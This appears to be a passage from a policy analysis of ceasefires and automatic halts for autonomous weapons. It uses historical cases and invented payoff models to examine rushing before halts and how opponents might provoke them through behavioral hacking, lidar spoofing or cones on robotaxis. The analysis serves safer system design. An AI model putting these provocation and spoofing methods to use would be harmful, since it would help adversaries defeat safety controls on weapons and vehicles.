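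Israel launched a large ground offensive in Lebanon in August 2006, around the time the UN Security Council adopted a ceasefire resolution. It wanted to reduce Hezbollah's rocket fire, change the course of the war, and get a faster or better diplomatic settlement. The cabinet had approved the plan in principle on 9 August and left the prime minister and defence minister to decide when to start, depending on progress at the UN. The fighting stopped at 8 a.m. on 14 August, according to the Los Angeles Times.

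The Winograd Commission (2008), which investigated the war for the Israeli government, found that the offensive produced no military gains. It found no sign that political or military leaders had seriously considered whether 60 hours was enough to achieve anything useful. Israel had not prepared its forces for a large ground operation until the first week of August, so the hurry followed weeks of indecision. But the commission refused to judge the decision to launch the offensive by its result, and considered it legitimate on the facts available at the time. It could not tell whether the offensive had improved the diplomatic settlement.

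Armies may also fight harder before there is any deal. The OSCE's monitors in Ukraine reported on 10 February 2015 that fighting had surged ahead of the Minsk talks. An army that gains ground at that stage may be able to demand more in the negotiations, whereas after the deal it can only try to improve its military position.

### Destroying targets while there is time

President Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran early on 24 June 2025 in Israel, according to the Alma Research and Education Center's *Daily Report*. It took effect at 7 a.m. Israeli time. But the two sides had different deadlines. Under Trump's plan, Iran would stop first and Israel 12 hours later, according to The Tatva, an Indian news site. Iran's foreign minister offered to stop if Israel did so by 4 a.m. Tehran time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that heavy Israeli strikes on Tehran and other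 cities continued until shortly before 4 a.m.

One predawn Israeli strike killed a nuclear scientist, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, at his father-in-law's home, according to Iranian state television. A pause can put such a target out of reach, because a person whose location an enemy knows tonight may be somewhere else next week. A fixed target such as a factory will still be there after the pause, though it may be better defended.

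Iran launched five missile attacks on Israel in the seven hours before the ceasefire and two soon after it began, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Iranian officials first denied the later launches and then called them a response to an Israeli attack. The five earlier attacks involved about 20 missiles. One hit an apartment building in Beersheba, killing three women and an off-duty soldier, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths. That strike could hardly have changed the military balance, so Iran may have wanted to fire the last shot.

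Trump complained that as soon as the ceasefire deal was made, Israel dropped "the biggest load that we've seen", according to All Israel News (2025). This suggests that Israel rushed to strike before the ceasefire began, but Trump was angry and gave no figures. Israel and Iran had already been attacking each other for 12 days, so some of that night's strikes would probably have happened without a ceasefire.

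### Orders that nobody changed

On 8 November 1918 Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander, gave German delegates 72 hours to accept his armistice terms. They signed shortly after 5 a.m. on the 11th, and the fighting was due to stop at 11 a.m. Foch had wanted six hours to get the news to his generals, according to the US National Guard.

General John Pershing, who commanded the American forces, passed on the news without telling his subordinates whether to keep attacking in the meantime. They made different choices, as Joseph Persico describes in HistoryNet. Major General William Haan refused a request to attack, saying that he would not throw away lives to tidy up a map. Major General William Wright sent a brigade to capture the town of Stenay, partly because his men needed somewhere to bathe, and his division suffered 365 casualties in the final hours. In the 81st Division, a regimental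 commander told his soldiers to take cover, but a superior overruled him and ordered them forward 40 minutes before the war ended.

The armistice required Germany to leave France and Belgium within 14 days, so the Allies could soon have walked into any town they captured that morning. Brigadier General Fox Conner, Pershing's chief of operations, defended the attacks in a newspaper report of January 1920, *Gen. Connor Answers Sherbourne's Charge*. He said that Foch had ordered the armies to press any attack already under way, and that they needed the best possible position in case Germany failed to sign. This defence is reasonable for attacks launched before the signing but weaker for those launched afterwards, unless the generals thought Germany would break the armistice.

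Brigadier General John Sherburne, a former artillery commander, gave a congressional committee a different explanation. He said that the army judged divisions by how much ground they took, and that commanders were terrified of Pershing's headquarters. He and his operations officer had telephoned their superiors to ask whether they could cancel an attack, and officers at every level told them the order stood.

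Few of these attacks were strictly rushes, since most of the generals were carrying out existing plans. The clearest exception is the US Second Army, which moved an assault from 11 November to 10 November. Conner told the committee that the army did so partly to make the German delegates sign, and partly because its own troops had started to believe the war was over.

The casualty figures do not clearly show a surge either. The day's fighting killed 2,738 soldiers on all sides, according to a US First Army newsletter published by DVIDS, the American military's media service. An average day on the Western Front killed about 2,250. The 2,738 deaths are a high toll for 11 hours of fighting, but counts for the day can include men who died of older wounds, as the History Learning Site notes about the Commonwealth's 863 dead. A better comparison would be with the first ten days of November, when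 the armies were fighting the same campaign.

### Does violence rise before ceasefires?

Famous last-minute battles are a poor guide to how often armies rush, for the same reason that famous betrayals are a poor guide to truces. *Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample, combining weekly counts of battle deaths in civil wars from 1989 to 2018 with a new list of ceasefires. Its statistical model assumes that each country is in one of three conditions every week: non-violent, stable violence or intensified violence. Stable violence typically meant about four deaths a week, and intensified violence about 239.

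In the two weeks before a ceasefire, countries in stable violence were more likely to move into intensified violence. The published estimates imply that the weekly chance of this rose from about 0.25 per cent to 1.4 per cent for a country that was average in other ways. Countries already in intensified violence became less likely to turn peaceful the following week, with the chance falling from about 9 per cent to 3 per cent.

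Williams and colleagues suggest that parties fight harder before a ceasefire to gain the strongest position. They also point out that worse violence gives the parties more reason to agree to one. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues found in *Costs and Cover* (2022) that ceasefires are more likely when violence is intense. Both explanations could be true, and this finding alone can't show how much each contributes.

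The finding also depends on uncertain estimates of battle deaths. With the lowest estimates, already intense fighting became deadlier before a ceasefire, but with the highest it became less deadly. The risk of moving into intensified violence was greater with either estimate. The two-week period also ends before the calendar week in which the ceasefire starts, so it leaves out the last hours before the ceasefire. A rush like the one Ukraine alleged at Debaltseve would mostly fall outside that period.

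A more recent case has similar problems. Russian strikes killed at least 73 Ukrainian civilians between 4 and 8 May 2026, just before a three-day truce, according to the *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) by ACLED, which tracks political violence. ACLED saw this as part of a trend around ceasefires, and later reported that the number of civilians killed in targeted attacks in the war fell by 42 per cent the following week. But Russia and Ukraine had each already announced a separate truce for the week of the strikes, according to the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for May 2-9, 2026* (2026), so it is unclear which deadline, if any, the Russians had in mind. ACLED thought they were trying to put psychological pressure on Ukrainians, which does not require a deadline.

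### When does rushing pay?

Suppose a commander can attack now with a 60 per cent chance of success, or finish preparing and attack with a 90 per cent chance. If a halt begins before the preparations are complete, the enemy will use it to repair its defences and move its most valuable equipment. The prepared attack will then be worth only 30 per cent of what it would have been. If success is worth 1 and p is the chance that the halt comes first, the two choices are worth:

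attack now = 0.6

wait = 0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × 0.3 × p = 0.9 − 0.63p

They are equal when p is 0.3 ÷ 0.63, or about 48 per cent. If a halt is more likely than that, the commander should rush.

Now suppose the prepared attack would keep 80 per cent of its value if the halt came first. Waiting is worth at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, even if the halt is certain. This is more than the 0.6 from rushing, so waiting is better however likely the halt is. With these odds of success, a commander has no reason to rush if the attack would keep more than two-thirds of its value.

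The easiest way to preserve that value is to keep the halt short. If it lasts five seconds, the defender can repair nothing and the target will probably still be there. A halt of several days would give the defender time to recover, which would also make an attacker keener to strike before the halt began. If the halt left interceptors running, an attacker that wanted to exploit the halt itself would gain less, but one that only wanted to finish its attack would still have reason to hurry.

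These numbers are invented, and the commander in the example cares only about winning this attack. The result also depends on how much preparation improves the attack's chance of success. If a rushed attack had an 80 per cent chance of success, the commander would rush once the chance of a halt passed about 16 per cent.

### How far the comparison with markets holds

Traders can sell in a fraction of a second, but a missile may need minutes to reach a distant target, and a tank column needs hours. If a halt might begin within a minute, only weapons already close to their targets, such as drones waiting nearby, could strike before it. If the halt lets weapons in flight continue, an attacker only needs to launch them before it begins, but if it makes drones turn back, they must also reach their targets by then.

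An investor who sells early may get a bad price, but an attacker also risks retaliation. If that risk lowers the value of a rushed attack from 0.6 to 0.5, the chance of a halt must exceed about 63 per cent before rushing is worthwhile. But a commander who expects the enemy to rush may attack first to avoid being hit, which is the problem Schelling described with his example of an armed householder and burglar.

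No one could make the rebels at Debaltseve stop fighting the way a stock exchange can make everyone stop trading. An army that plans to break a halt does not need to rush to act before it starts. The pressure to rush would therefore fall mainly on forces that expect to obey, including those whose software would prevent them from breaking the halt. A treaty that made cheating technically difficult would also make an early attack more attractive.

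The comparison holds well in one respect, because a rush to act can bring on the halt in both cases. In a market, selling pushes the price towards the threshold for a halt. In a war, an early attack would raise the escalation metric that Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose, since it would add combatants and perhaps new fronts or weapons.

Suppose two commanders both face the choice in the first example, and each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a halt before preparations are complete if neither rushes. Waiting is worth about 0.71, so both wait. But if one expects the other to attack now, that commander might put the chance of a halt at 60 per cent. Waiting is then worth only about 0.52, so that commander attacks too. As with the funds selling shares near a price limit, the commanders can prove right whether they expect each other to wait or to attack. But the damage from the attacks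 is permanent, unlike a fall in a share price, which can reverse the same afternoon.

The market evidence is mixed on whether traders rush. Some price movements that look like a rush happen because buyers withdraw. Soldiers sometimes hold back too. On the last morning of the war in 1918, German machine-gunners stopped firing and tried to wave back Henry Gunther, an American private who was charging at them. He kept coming, and they shot him at 10:59 a.m. An autonomous weapon would not hold its fire like this unless someone had programmed it to, and it would not question an order as Haan did.

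### A known deadline and an unknown one

The four ceasefires had published start times, though the two sides in June 2025 had reason to disagree about theirs. A commander who knows the deadline can work out whether there is time to prepare an attack before it. If six hours are left and preparation takes four, there is no need to rush. If preparation takes ten, the choice in the first example is between 0.6 now and 0.27 after the ceasefire, so the commander should attack at once.

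An automatic halt starts when a measurement crosses a threshold, so both sides have to guess when it will come. Suppose that at a tense moment there is a 5 per cent chance of a halt in each minute. A commander who needs 10 minutes to prepare faces a 40 per cent chance that the halt will come first and should wait, while one who needs 15 minutes faces a 54 per cent chance and should attack now. If the fighting dies down and the risk drops to 1 per cent a minute, the second commander should wait too. Keeping the threshold secret would make these guesses less accurate, but either side might still rush if it thought the risk of a halt was high.

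This uncertainty could increase or reduce rushing. A commander who can't tell whether a halt is coming may not want to spoil a good plan over a small risk. But the temptation to rush could arise many times in a single battle, whenever the measurement rose, and software could act on it within seconds. In 1918, by contrast, generals had three days to think about the deadline, and some chose to do nothing.

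Some of the motives from past ceasefires would also matter less. If an automatic halt takes effect at once, there is no six-hour gap in which soldiers keep attacking under old orders. A pause of a few minutes does not settle a border, and no one is negotiating terms when it starts. Both would change if the two governments had to agree before fighting could resume. Forces would still have a reason to destroy a target before it moves, and that reason may be stronger when their drones have just found something valuable.

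For these reasons, last-minute offensives before scheduled ceasefires do not directly show that forces would rush to act before an automatic halt. They do show that some commanders will sacrifice lives for an opportunity that is about to end, even one of little value. An experiment like Ackert's artificial market, with officers or combat software instead of traders, would be a closer test. The players would choose when to attack while a visible escalation score rose towards the threshold for a halt, and the researchers could compare them with players who faced no halt.

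## Can an opponent make a defence switch itself off?

An opponent might provoke a halt to freeze a defence before an attack, save its own forces from a losing battle, or gain time for repairs. The simplest version of this trick works on people who use passwords.

Suppose a website locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. The rule stops a thief from trying thousands of passwords, but it also lets anyone who knows the username lock out the owner. Five wrong guesses every half hour, or 240 a day, would keep the account locked indefinitely. Security engineers call this denial of service. The lock is vulnerable even though it works as designed, because any stranger can trigger it with almost no effort.

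Some websites slow down repeated password guesses instead of locking the account, or block only the device making them. A weapon's software is harder to protect in this way, because it may not be able to tell who caused a signal it detects.

### Learning a weapon's rules

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) lists "behavioral hacking", which it defines as exploiting predictable behaviour, among the ways an enemy could make an autonomous weapon fail. It distinguishes this from ordinary hacking and from spoofing, which means sending false data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) groups spoofing and behavioral hacking together as an adversary's efforts to trigger an undesirable reaction from an AI system. Its example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and dives into them. Hamas could put a targeting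 radar on the roof of a school and get the Harpy to fire the first shot of a conflict. Hamas would need to know only that the drone attacks radars, and would not have to break into its software.

Leys worries about weapons that an enemy tricks into firing, but an enemy could use the same knowledge to stop a weapon from firing. In April 1999 an American officer was steering a missile towards a suspected radar in Serbia when what looked like a church steeple appeared on the screen. The officer ditched the missile in a field with three seconds to spare. The recording showed a church and no identifiable radar, so there is no sign that anyone set this up. But if a drone always broke off its attack near a church, an opponent would have good reason to place its radars beside churches.

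Better sensors would help only against false signals. An opponent with plenty of cheap drones could instead raise Brown, Gould and Hamilton's escalation metric by actually escalating. The sensors would detect this correctly, and the halt would begin as designed. Leys points out that a third party could also feed false information to a weapon, so an armed group that wanted two states' drones out of its way might try to trigger a halt between them.

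Leys (2018) argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy. This complicates a shared halt, which both sides must be able to predict before they will trust it. However, Leys also notes that militaries keep replacing their systems, so lessons from old encounters may not apply to new ones. An opponent that has studied one version of the software may find that an update has changed how it behaves.

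The problem is hard to avoid, and even one of Leys's own safety proposals has it. He suggests an "auto-off" for weapons that lose contact with their commanders. If an autonomous submarine went, say, 72 hours without confirmation that the war was still going on, it would stop hunting ships and fire only in self-defence. This would keep it from sinking a ship after a ceasefire if news of the ceasefire had not reached it. But an opponent could also make it stop hunting by cutting its communications for three days. Leys accepts that the feature might make a weapon too passive and so help the enemy, but he considers this a reasonable risk. The long delay makes the risk more reasonable, because a single message that gets through would restart the clock. With a one-hour delay, a brief disruption would be enough to stop the submarine hunting.

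He also proposes that a swarm of drones should absorb the first attack before shooting back, unless human lives are at risk. In his example, the swarm detects a missile that will destroy 5 to 10 per cent of its drones. It may dodge, but it may not fire until the missile explodes. Waiting seems to do little harm here because the attack is small, but an opponent that knew the rule could plan a much larger first attack.

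### Radars that went silent over Kosovo

The 1999 Kosovo campaign is probably the closest a real war has come to a provoked halt. NATO aircraft fired hundreds of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, and Yugoslav air defence crews often switched off their radars to survive. A radar that is off is much harder to hit, but it cannot guide a missile, so NATO could weaken the defences without destroying them.

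This suited the defenders too. Many of their mobile batteries survived the war and forced most NATO aircraft to stay at high altitude. On 27 March, a battery that used its radar only in short bursts shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft. The crews decided for themselves when switching on was worth the risk. A program that switched off the radar at every sign of an anti-radiation missile would give NATO the same benefit more reliably, and the defenders would lose the crews' judgement about when to switch it back on.

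How long a radar has to stay silent depends on the weapon used against it. According to Scharre, the American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If crews kept their radars silent for as long as the weapon might be overhead, a single Harpy would leave the defence exposed more than 30 times as long as a HARM would, and perhaps keep several radars silent at once.

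### The Patriot restrictions of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders restricted their Patriot air defences after the system shot down two friendly aircraft. The enemy did not provoke this, but it shows how few errors it took for commanders to stop trusting a defence that was working well against its intended targets.

The Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But on 24 March, a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly failed, and the crew accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen. The next day, an American F-16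 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that had locked on to his aircraft, and destroyed its radar.

Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the aftermath of the Tornado's loss in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Batteries left their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on a Patriot's screen. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was available. Its interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

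The standby rule had a scope and a clear restart procedure, but the officer either did not know or had forgotten what restarting would do. An opponent that provoked a halt might therefore benefit from both the pause and any mistakes when the defence came back on.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews now needed specific permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a CNAS commentary, Scharre considers the loss of trust even more damaging than the accidents. Trust was also slow to return. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force, 14 years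 after the war.

The known causes were all on the American side: poor identification equipment, software better suited to heavy missile attacks than to crowded skies, weak links between air-defence systems, and crews who had learned to trust the computer. The restriction was reasonable, since Iraq had few missiles to fire and the coalition had thousands of flights to protect. An enemy with hundreds of missiles left would have gained far more from it, and so would have had a strong interest in making the Patriot look unreliable. It might not have needed access to the Patriot's computers to do this. CNAS warns that enemies can undermine an AI system by leaving false data in its surroundings.

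### Cones, false obstacles and cancelled orders

Robotaxis are a good civilian test because they stop when they cannot interpret what is happening, and anybody can walk up to one. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car. They put cones on cars run by Cruise and Waymo, the two companies operating there, to protest against plans to expand the service. A car usually stayed put until somebody took the cone off. The activists needed no technical skill. The cars' designers had chosen stopping as the safe response to something strange. Stopping was safe for people nearby, but it also let one person with a few cones block a street.

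Cruise lost its permission to carry passengers without a driver in California that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024. Waymo has grown and updated its software many times, so the cone protest is weak evidence of how its current cars would react. But in December 2025, many of its cars stopped in the road when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and that the power cut had caused a surge of these requests. Nobody provoked these stops, but they suggest that a halt which needs human approval to end could last far longer when many machines stop together.

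Researchers have also used false sensor signals to stop simulated cars. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao and colleagues (2019) showed that false signals to a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, could make its software detect an obstacle directly ahead. In simulation, this could make a moving car brake suddenly or keep a stationary one from setting off. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato and colleagues (2024) tested nine lidar models and found that features of newer ones, such as irregularly timed pulses, defeated earlier ways of inserting false objects. Some of the newer sensors could still be made to miss real objects.

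A case from financial markets had a larger effect. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating prices, including on the day of the 2010 Flash Crash. He had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders and their programs would react to false demand. He later pleaded guilty. An American regulator said he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders that helped bring about the crash, although other researchers blame several causes. Scharre counts this as behavioral hacking. The trader wanted to move prices and had no interest in the five-second pause that followed, whereas investors in Shenzhen bought shares in order to hit a price limit.

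In all three civilian cases, the target's owner was not expecting an attack. An army would expect one and test for it, but its opponent would also have far more money and skill than the protesters who used cones.

### Sensitive triggers are cheaper to provoke

Designers have to decide how much evidence of escalation should trigger a halt. A halt that begins after four attacks in a minute will catch more of the dangerous clashes than one that begins after 20, but an opponent will also need only four drones to provoke it.

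Suppose an opponent loses 1 unit, perhaps one expendable drone boat, with each provocation, and each provocation has a 30 per cent chance of tripping the halt. A halt saves the opponent 5 units, the same number the attackers saved in the earlier salvo example by firing at a force that could not fire back. The average saving is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 units, which is more than the 1 unit lost, so provocation is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the chance of tripping the halt falls below 20 per cent, which is the loss divided by the saving.

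The table shows what might happen at three settings of the same trigger. The percentages are invented.

| Sensitivity | Real escalations it catches | Provocations that trip it | Opponent's average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | −0.5 |
| Medium | 75 per cent | 20 per cent | 0 |
| High | 90 per cent | 30 per cent | 0.5 |

The right setting depends on how often accidental escalations and provocations occur. Suppose the defender loses 40 units in an accidental escalation that nobody stops. The high setting stops a further 15 per cent of these escalations compared with the medium one, saving an average of 6 units per accidental escalation. But the defender also loses an average of 1.5 units per provocation at the high setting, if it loses what the opponent gains. More than four provocations for every accidental escalation would therefore outweigh the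 benefit. A setting just below medium would then be better, because the opponent would have no reason to provoke the defender. The high setting is worth having if accidental escalations are common and provocations are rare.

Nobody knows this ratio for autonomous forces, but figures from Iraq show how false alarms can outnumber real threats even without an opponent's help. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots faced nine missiles, a friendly-to-enemy ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how hard it was to pick out the right targets among them. If a system caught all nine missiles but also mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms, and more than four-fifths of its alarms would be wrong. The real task was harder because 60 batteries were in use, and the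 Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

Frequent false alarms also hide deliberate ones. Scharre writes that sharp price falls trip a handful of circuit breakers on American exchanges on an average day, but tripped more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. An investigator might notice one suspicious halt among five, but would be unlikely to find it among 1,000. If forces halted after every friendly-fire incident, a deliberately triggered halt would be hard to find for the same reason. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, an article about a non-fatal shootdown in 2026, reports that some estimates attribute up to 20 per cent of wartime casualties to friendly fire.

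### Why a provocation might fail

In the example, an attempt fails to trigger the halt 70 per cent of the time, and the opponent then uses up its drone boat for nothing. It can try again, and the chance that at least one of three attempts works is about 66 per cent. But it also needs an attack ready whenever the halt begins, particularly if the halt is short. If keeping that attack ready costs more than 0.5 units per attempt, provocation is no longer worthwhile.

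Each failed attempt may also warn the defender, as the premature attacks at Tet did in 1968. A strange burst of activity that almost triggers a halt is a good reason to look for a larger force nearby. People are better than machines at noticing that a signal makes no sense. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed a computer's report of five American missiles, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. The software that controls a halt could also test whether an escalation looks plausible, but it would catch only the tricks its designers had thought of. Soldiers also differ from one another, whereas a provocation that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software.

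The opponent also risks retaliation. If retaliation would mean a loss of 2 units, a 25 per cent chance of it cancels the average gain of 0.5. The threat of retaliation deters best in a tense peace. It adds little against a government that has already decided to invade, because that government expects retaliation anyway. The defender must also be able to show who caused the halt. Leys proposes an "orange box" rule, under which a weapon saves the data behind its decision before it fires in anticipatory self-defence, and sends a copy to another system if it can. The rule could also cover the data that triggered a halt. These records would expose a false signal more easily than a real escalation, which the opponent could blame on an overexcited commander.

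If the halt binds both sides, the side that provokes it must stop too. That removes most of the benefit for an army that wants to attack, unless it plans to cheat or has weapons the halt does not cover. Having to stop does not deter an army that is losing and only wants the fighting to end.

Designers can make provocation harder without giving up sensitivity. They could require two different kinds of sensor to agree, which would help against false signals but not against real escalation. They could give more weight to how fast the force's own weapons are firing than to what the enemy seems to be doing. An opponent would then have to draw fire, which usually takes more resources than faking an attack. They could also make the first halt automatic but require a person to approve another within the same hour. This would prevent an opponent from keeping the force frozen the way repeated wrong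 passwords keep an account locked, but it would give less protection if a second clash began by accident.

The most direct remedy is to make a successful provocation worth less to the opponent. If a shorter or narrower halt cut the opponent's gain from 5 units to 3, the opponent would get back only 0.9 units for each unit spent at the high setting in the table. The designers could then keep the sensitive trigger, because the opponent would lose money by provoking it.

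## What should keep running when a force halts?

An opponent has less reason to provoke a partial halt than a total one, so designers have to decide which functions keep running during a halt. Engineers make a similar decision about any machine that might develop a fault.

Engineers make some machines fail-safe, which means a fault puts the machine into a state they judge harmless, often inactivity. A train's air brakes come on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops, so a burst hose stops the train. A 1907 Hague convention applies the same idea to naval mines by requiring anchored contact mines to become harmless if they break loose from their moorings.

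An airliner landing automatically in thick fog cannot just stop when an autopilot fails, so it carries a spare that can finish the landing. This kind of system is called fail-operational, meaning that it keeps an essential function running after a fault. The F-16 fighter is deliberately unstable in flight, and no pilot could control it without its flight computer, so the designers gave that computer four parallel channels.

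A fail-deadly system does harm when something goes wrong, usually to deter people from interfering with it. A whistleblower might arrange for secret files to appear online if he stops logging in. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its nuclear forces could retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how much of it was automated.

Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, argued that autonomous weapons need fail-safes because an enemy might hack or deceive them. This makes sense for a drone that hunts tanks, which does no harm if it abandons its mission and returns to base. But Hall's list of autonomous systems also includes Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. If a halt switches Phalanx off, the missile can still hit the ship. Stopping makes a train safer because the danger comes from its own motion,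 but a force under attack is still in danger after it stops. In the earlier salvo example, the defenders lost all ten units under a full halt and five under an offence-only halt.

An autonomous force therefore needs fail-safe attack weapons and fail-operational defences. Redundant hardware alone will not make defences fail-operational. Four channels help when one breaks, but if they all run the same program and it mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, all four will make that error.

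A government that fears being helpless might choose a fail-deadly design instead, such as drones that strike back if their base stops transmitting. If the base's antenna broke during a halt, the drones could restart the fighting.

### Controls that armies already use

American and NATO air-defence crews already work under graded restrictions. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Commanders can set different restrictions for different threats, such as "weapons tight" for aircraft and "weapons free" for ballistic missiles.

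Weapons hold is the existing control closest to a halt that preserves defences. The radars stay on, and the crews stay at their posts and can still defend themselves. American rules of engagement treat self-defence as a right and a duty, and allow a unit to respond to a hostile act or a clear sign that one is coming. A program can't be given a sense of duty or a soldier's feel for intentions, so its designers would have to replace the self-defence exception with a measurable condition, such as an object being on course to hit the base within 30 seconds.

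The exception for defensive fire depends on identifying targets correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado mistook it for a missile aimed at radars, so a hold order with this exception would probably have allowed the shot.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires an autonomous weapon to finish each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

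CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) uses the same principle to explain why the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Officials worried that it would attack the wrong thing, especially on a long search. A data link would have let it get input from an operator, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

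If an interceptor ends its engagement or waits for an operator, the missile may land. The directive makes some allowance for this. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks are exempt, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones. But the directive regulates individual weapons, and does not set out which parts of a force should keep working if the rest stops.

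### Is the directive still in force?

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo about becoming an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that this memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. That requirement comes from the directive, so if the claim is right, it is unclear whether the rest of the directive still applies.

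It seems to have remained in force at least until the summer. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision and treated the 2023 text as current policy. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were working on the rewrite, and in late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. Limited searches in early December found no revised text, but the Pentagon may have issued one.

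Congress might also change the rules. A Senate defence bill contained detailed provisions on autonomous weapons, while the House version left more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It was unclear whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

The June memorandum also requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). A company could still build an automatic halt into a weapon, but presumably only if the government had agreed to it.

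Programmes may not closely follow the new directive, whatever it requires. KJZZ reports that in a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, three of ten officials working on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Nonbinding guidelines in a separate 2021 memo encourage this monitoring. Without it, nobody could be sure that a halt had left the right functions running.

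### A defence-preserving halt, function by function

The 2025 circuit-breaker proposal expressly keeps intelligence and surveillance running but leaves most other functions unsettled. The table's answers for the rest follow from one principle, that a function should continue if it protects a force without greatly helping it attack.

| Function | During the halt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Continues from each side's own territory | Commanders need to tell a breach from a false alarm |
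| Communications | Continues | Commanders need to pass on the halt, cancel it or report a breach |
| Interception | Continues against weapons about to hit | Missiles launched before the halt, or in breach of it, still arrive |
| Electronic defence | Continues against incoming weapons, but not against radars or command links | Wider jamming could blind the other side or block its halt order |
| Movement | Dodging, landing and withdrawal continue, but advances stop | Drones run out of power, while an advance prepares the next attack |
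| Counter-fire | Stops unless a person orders it | The other side may take it for a new attack |
| New attacks | Stop, and weapons that can turn back do so | Stopping them is the purpose of the halt |

A halt could leave search radars on but allow fire-control radars to lock on only to a weapon that is already approaching. A search radar scans the sky, while a fire-control radar follows one target closely enough to guide a missile to it. Locking on can provoke an attack, as it did when an American pilot destroyed a Patriot radar. Waiting to lock on would delay the defence by a few seconds, which is acceptable only if the search radar can detect weapons far enough away.

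Sensing can also conflict with interception. If both sides keep their reconnaissance drones flying, each side's interceptors may shoot at the other's drones, since a reconnaissance drone looks much like an attack drone from a distance. Each force would then see the other firing, even though both were obeying the halt. Keeping reconnaissance drones behind an agreed line would prevent most of these encounters but make it harder for each side to see what the other was doing.

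Communications are harder to divide into those that should stop and those that should continue, because the same encrypted link can carry an order to stop, a warning of a breach or the plan for the next attack, and an opponent cannot tell which. Cutting the link would also leave each drone to act on its last orders. Each side probably has to accept that the other will use its links to prepare during a halt.

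Some weapons cannot receive the order to stop. A ballistic missile continues to its target once launched, so the other side's interceptors have to stop it. A mine may wait for months. CNAS describes CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that sat on a deep-water mooring, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one without further human action. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so such a minefield would probably stay active throughout a short halt. Its owner could reveal its location, but the minefield would then lose much of its value. The 2023 directive does not cover mines.

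### When defence looks like attack

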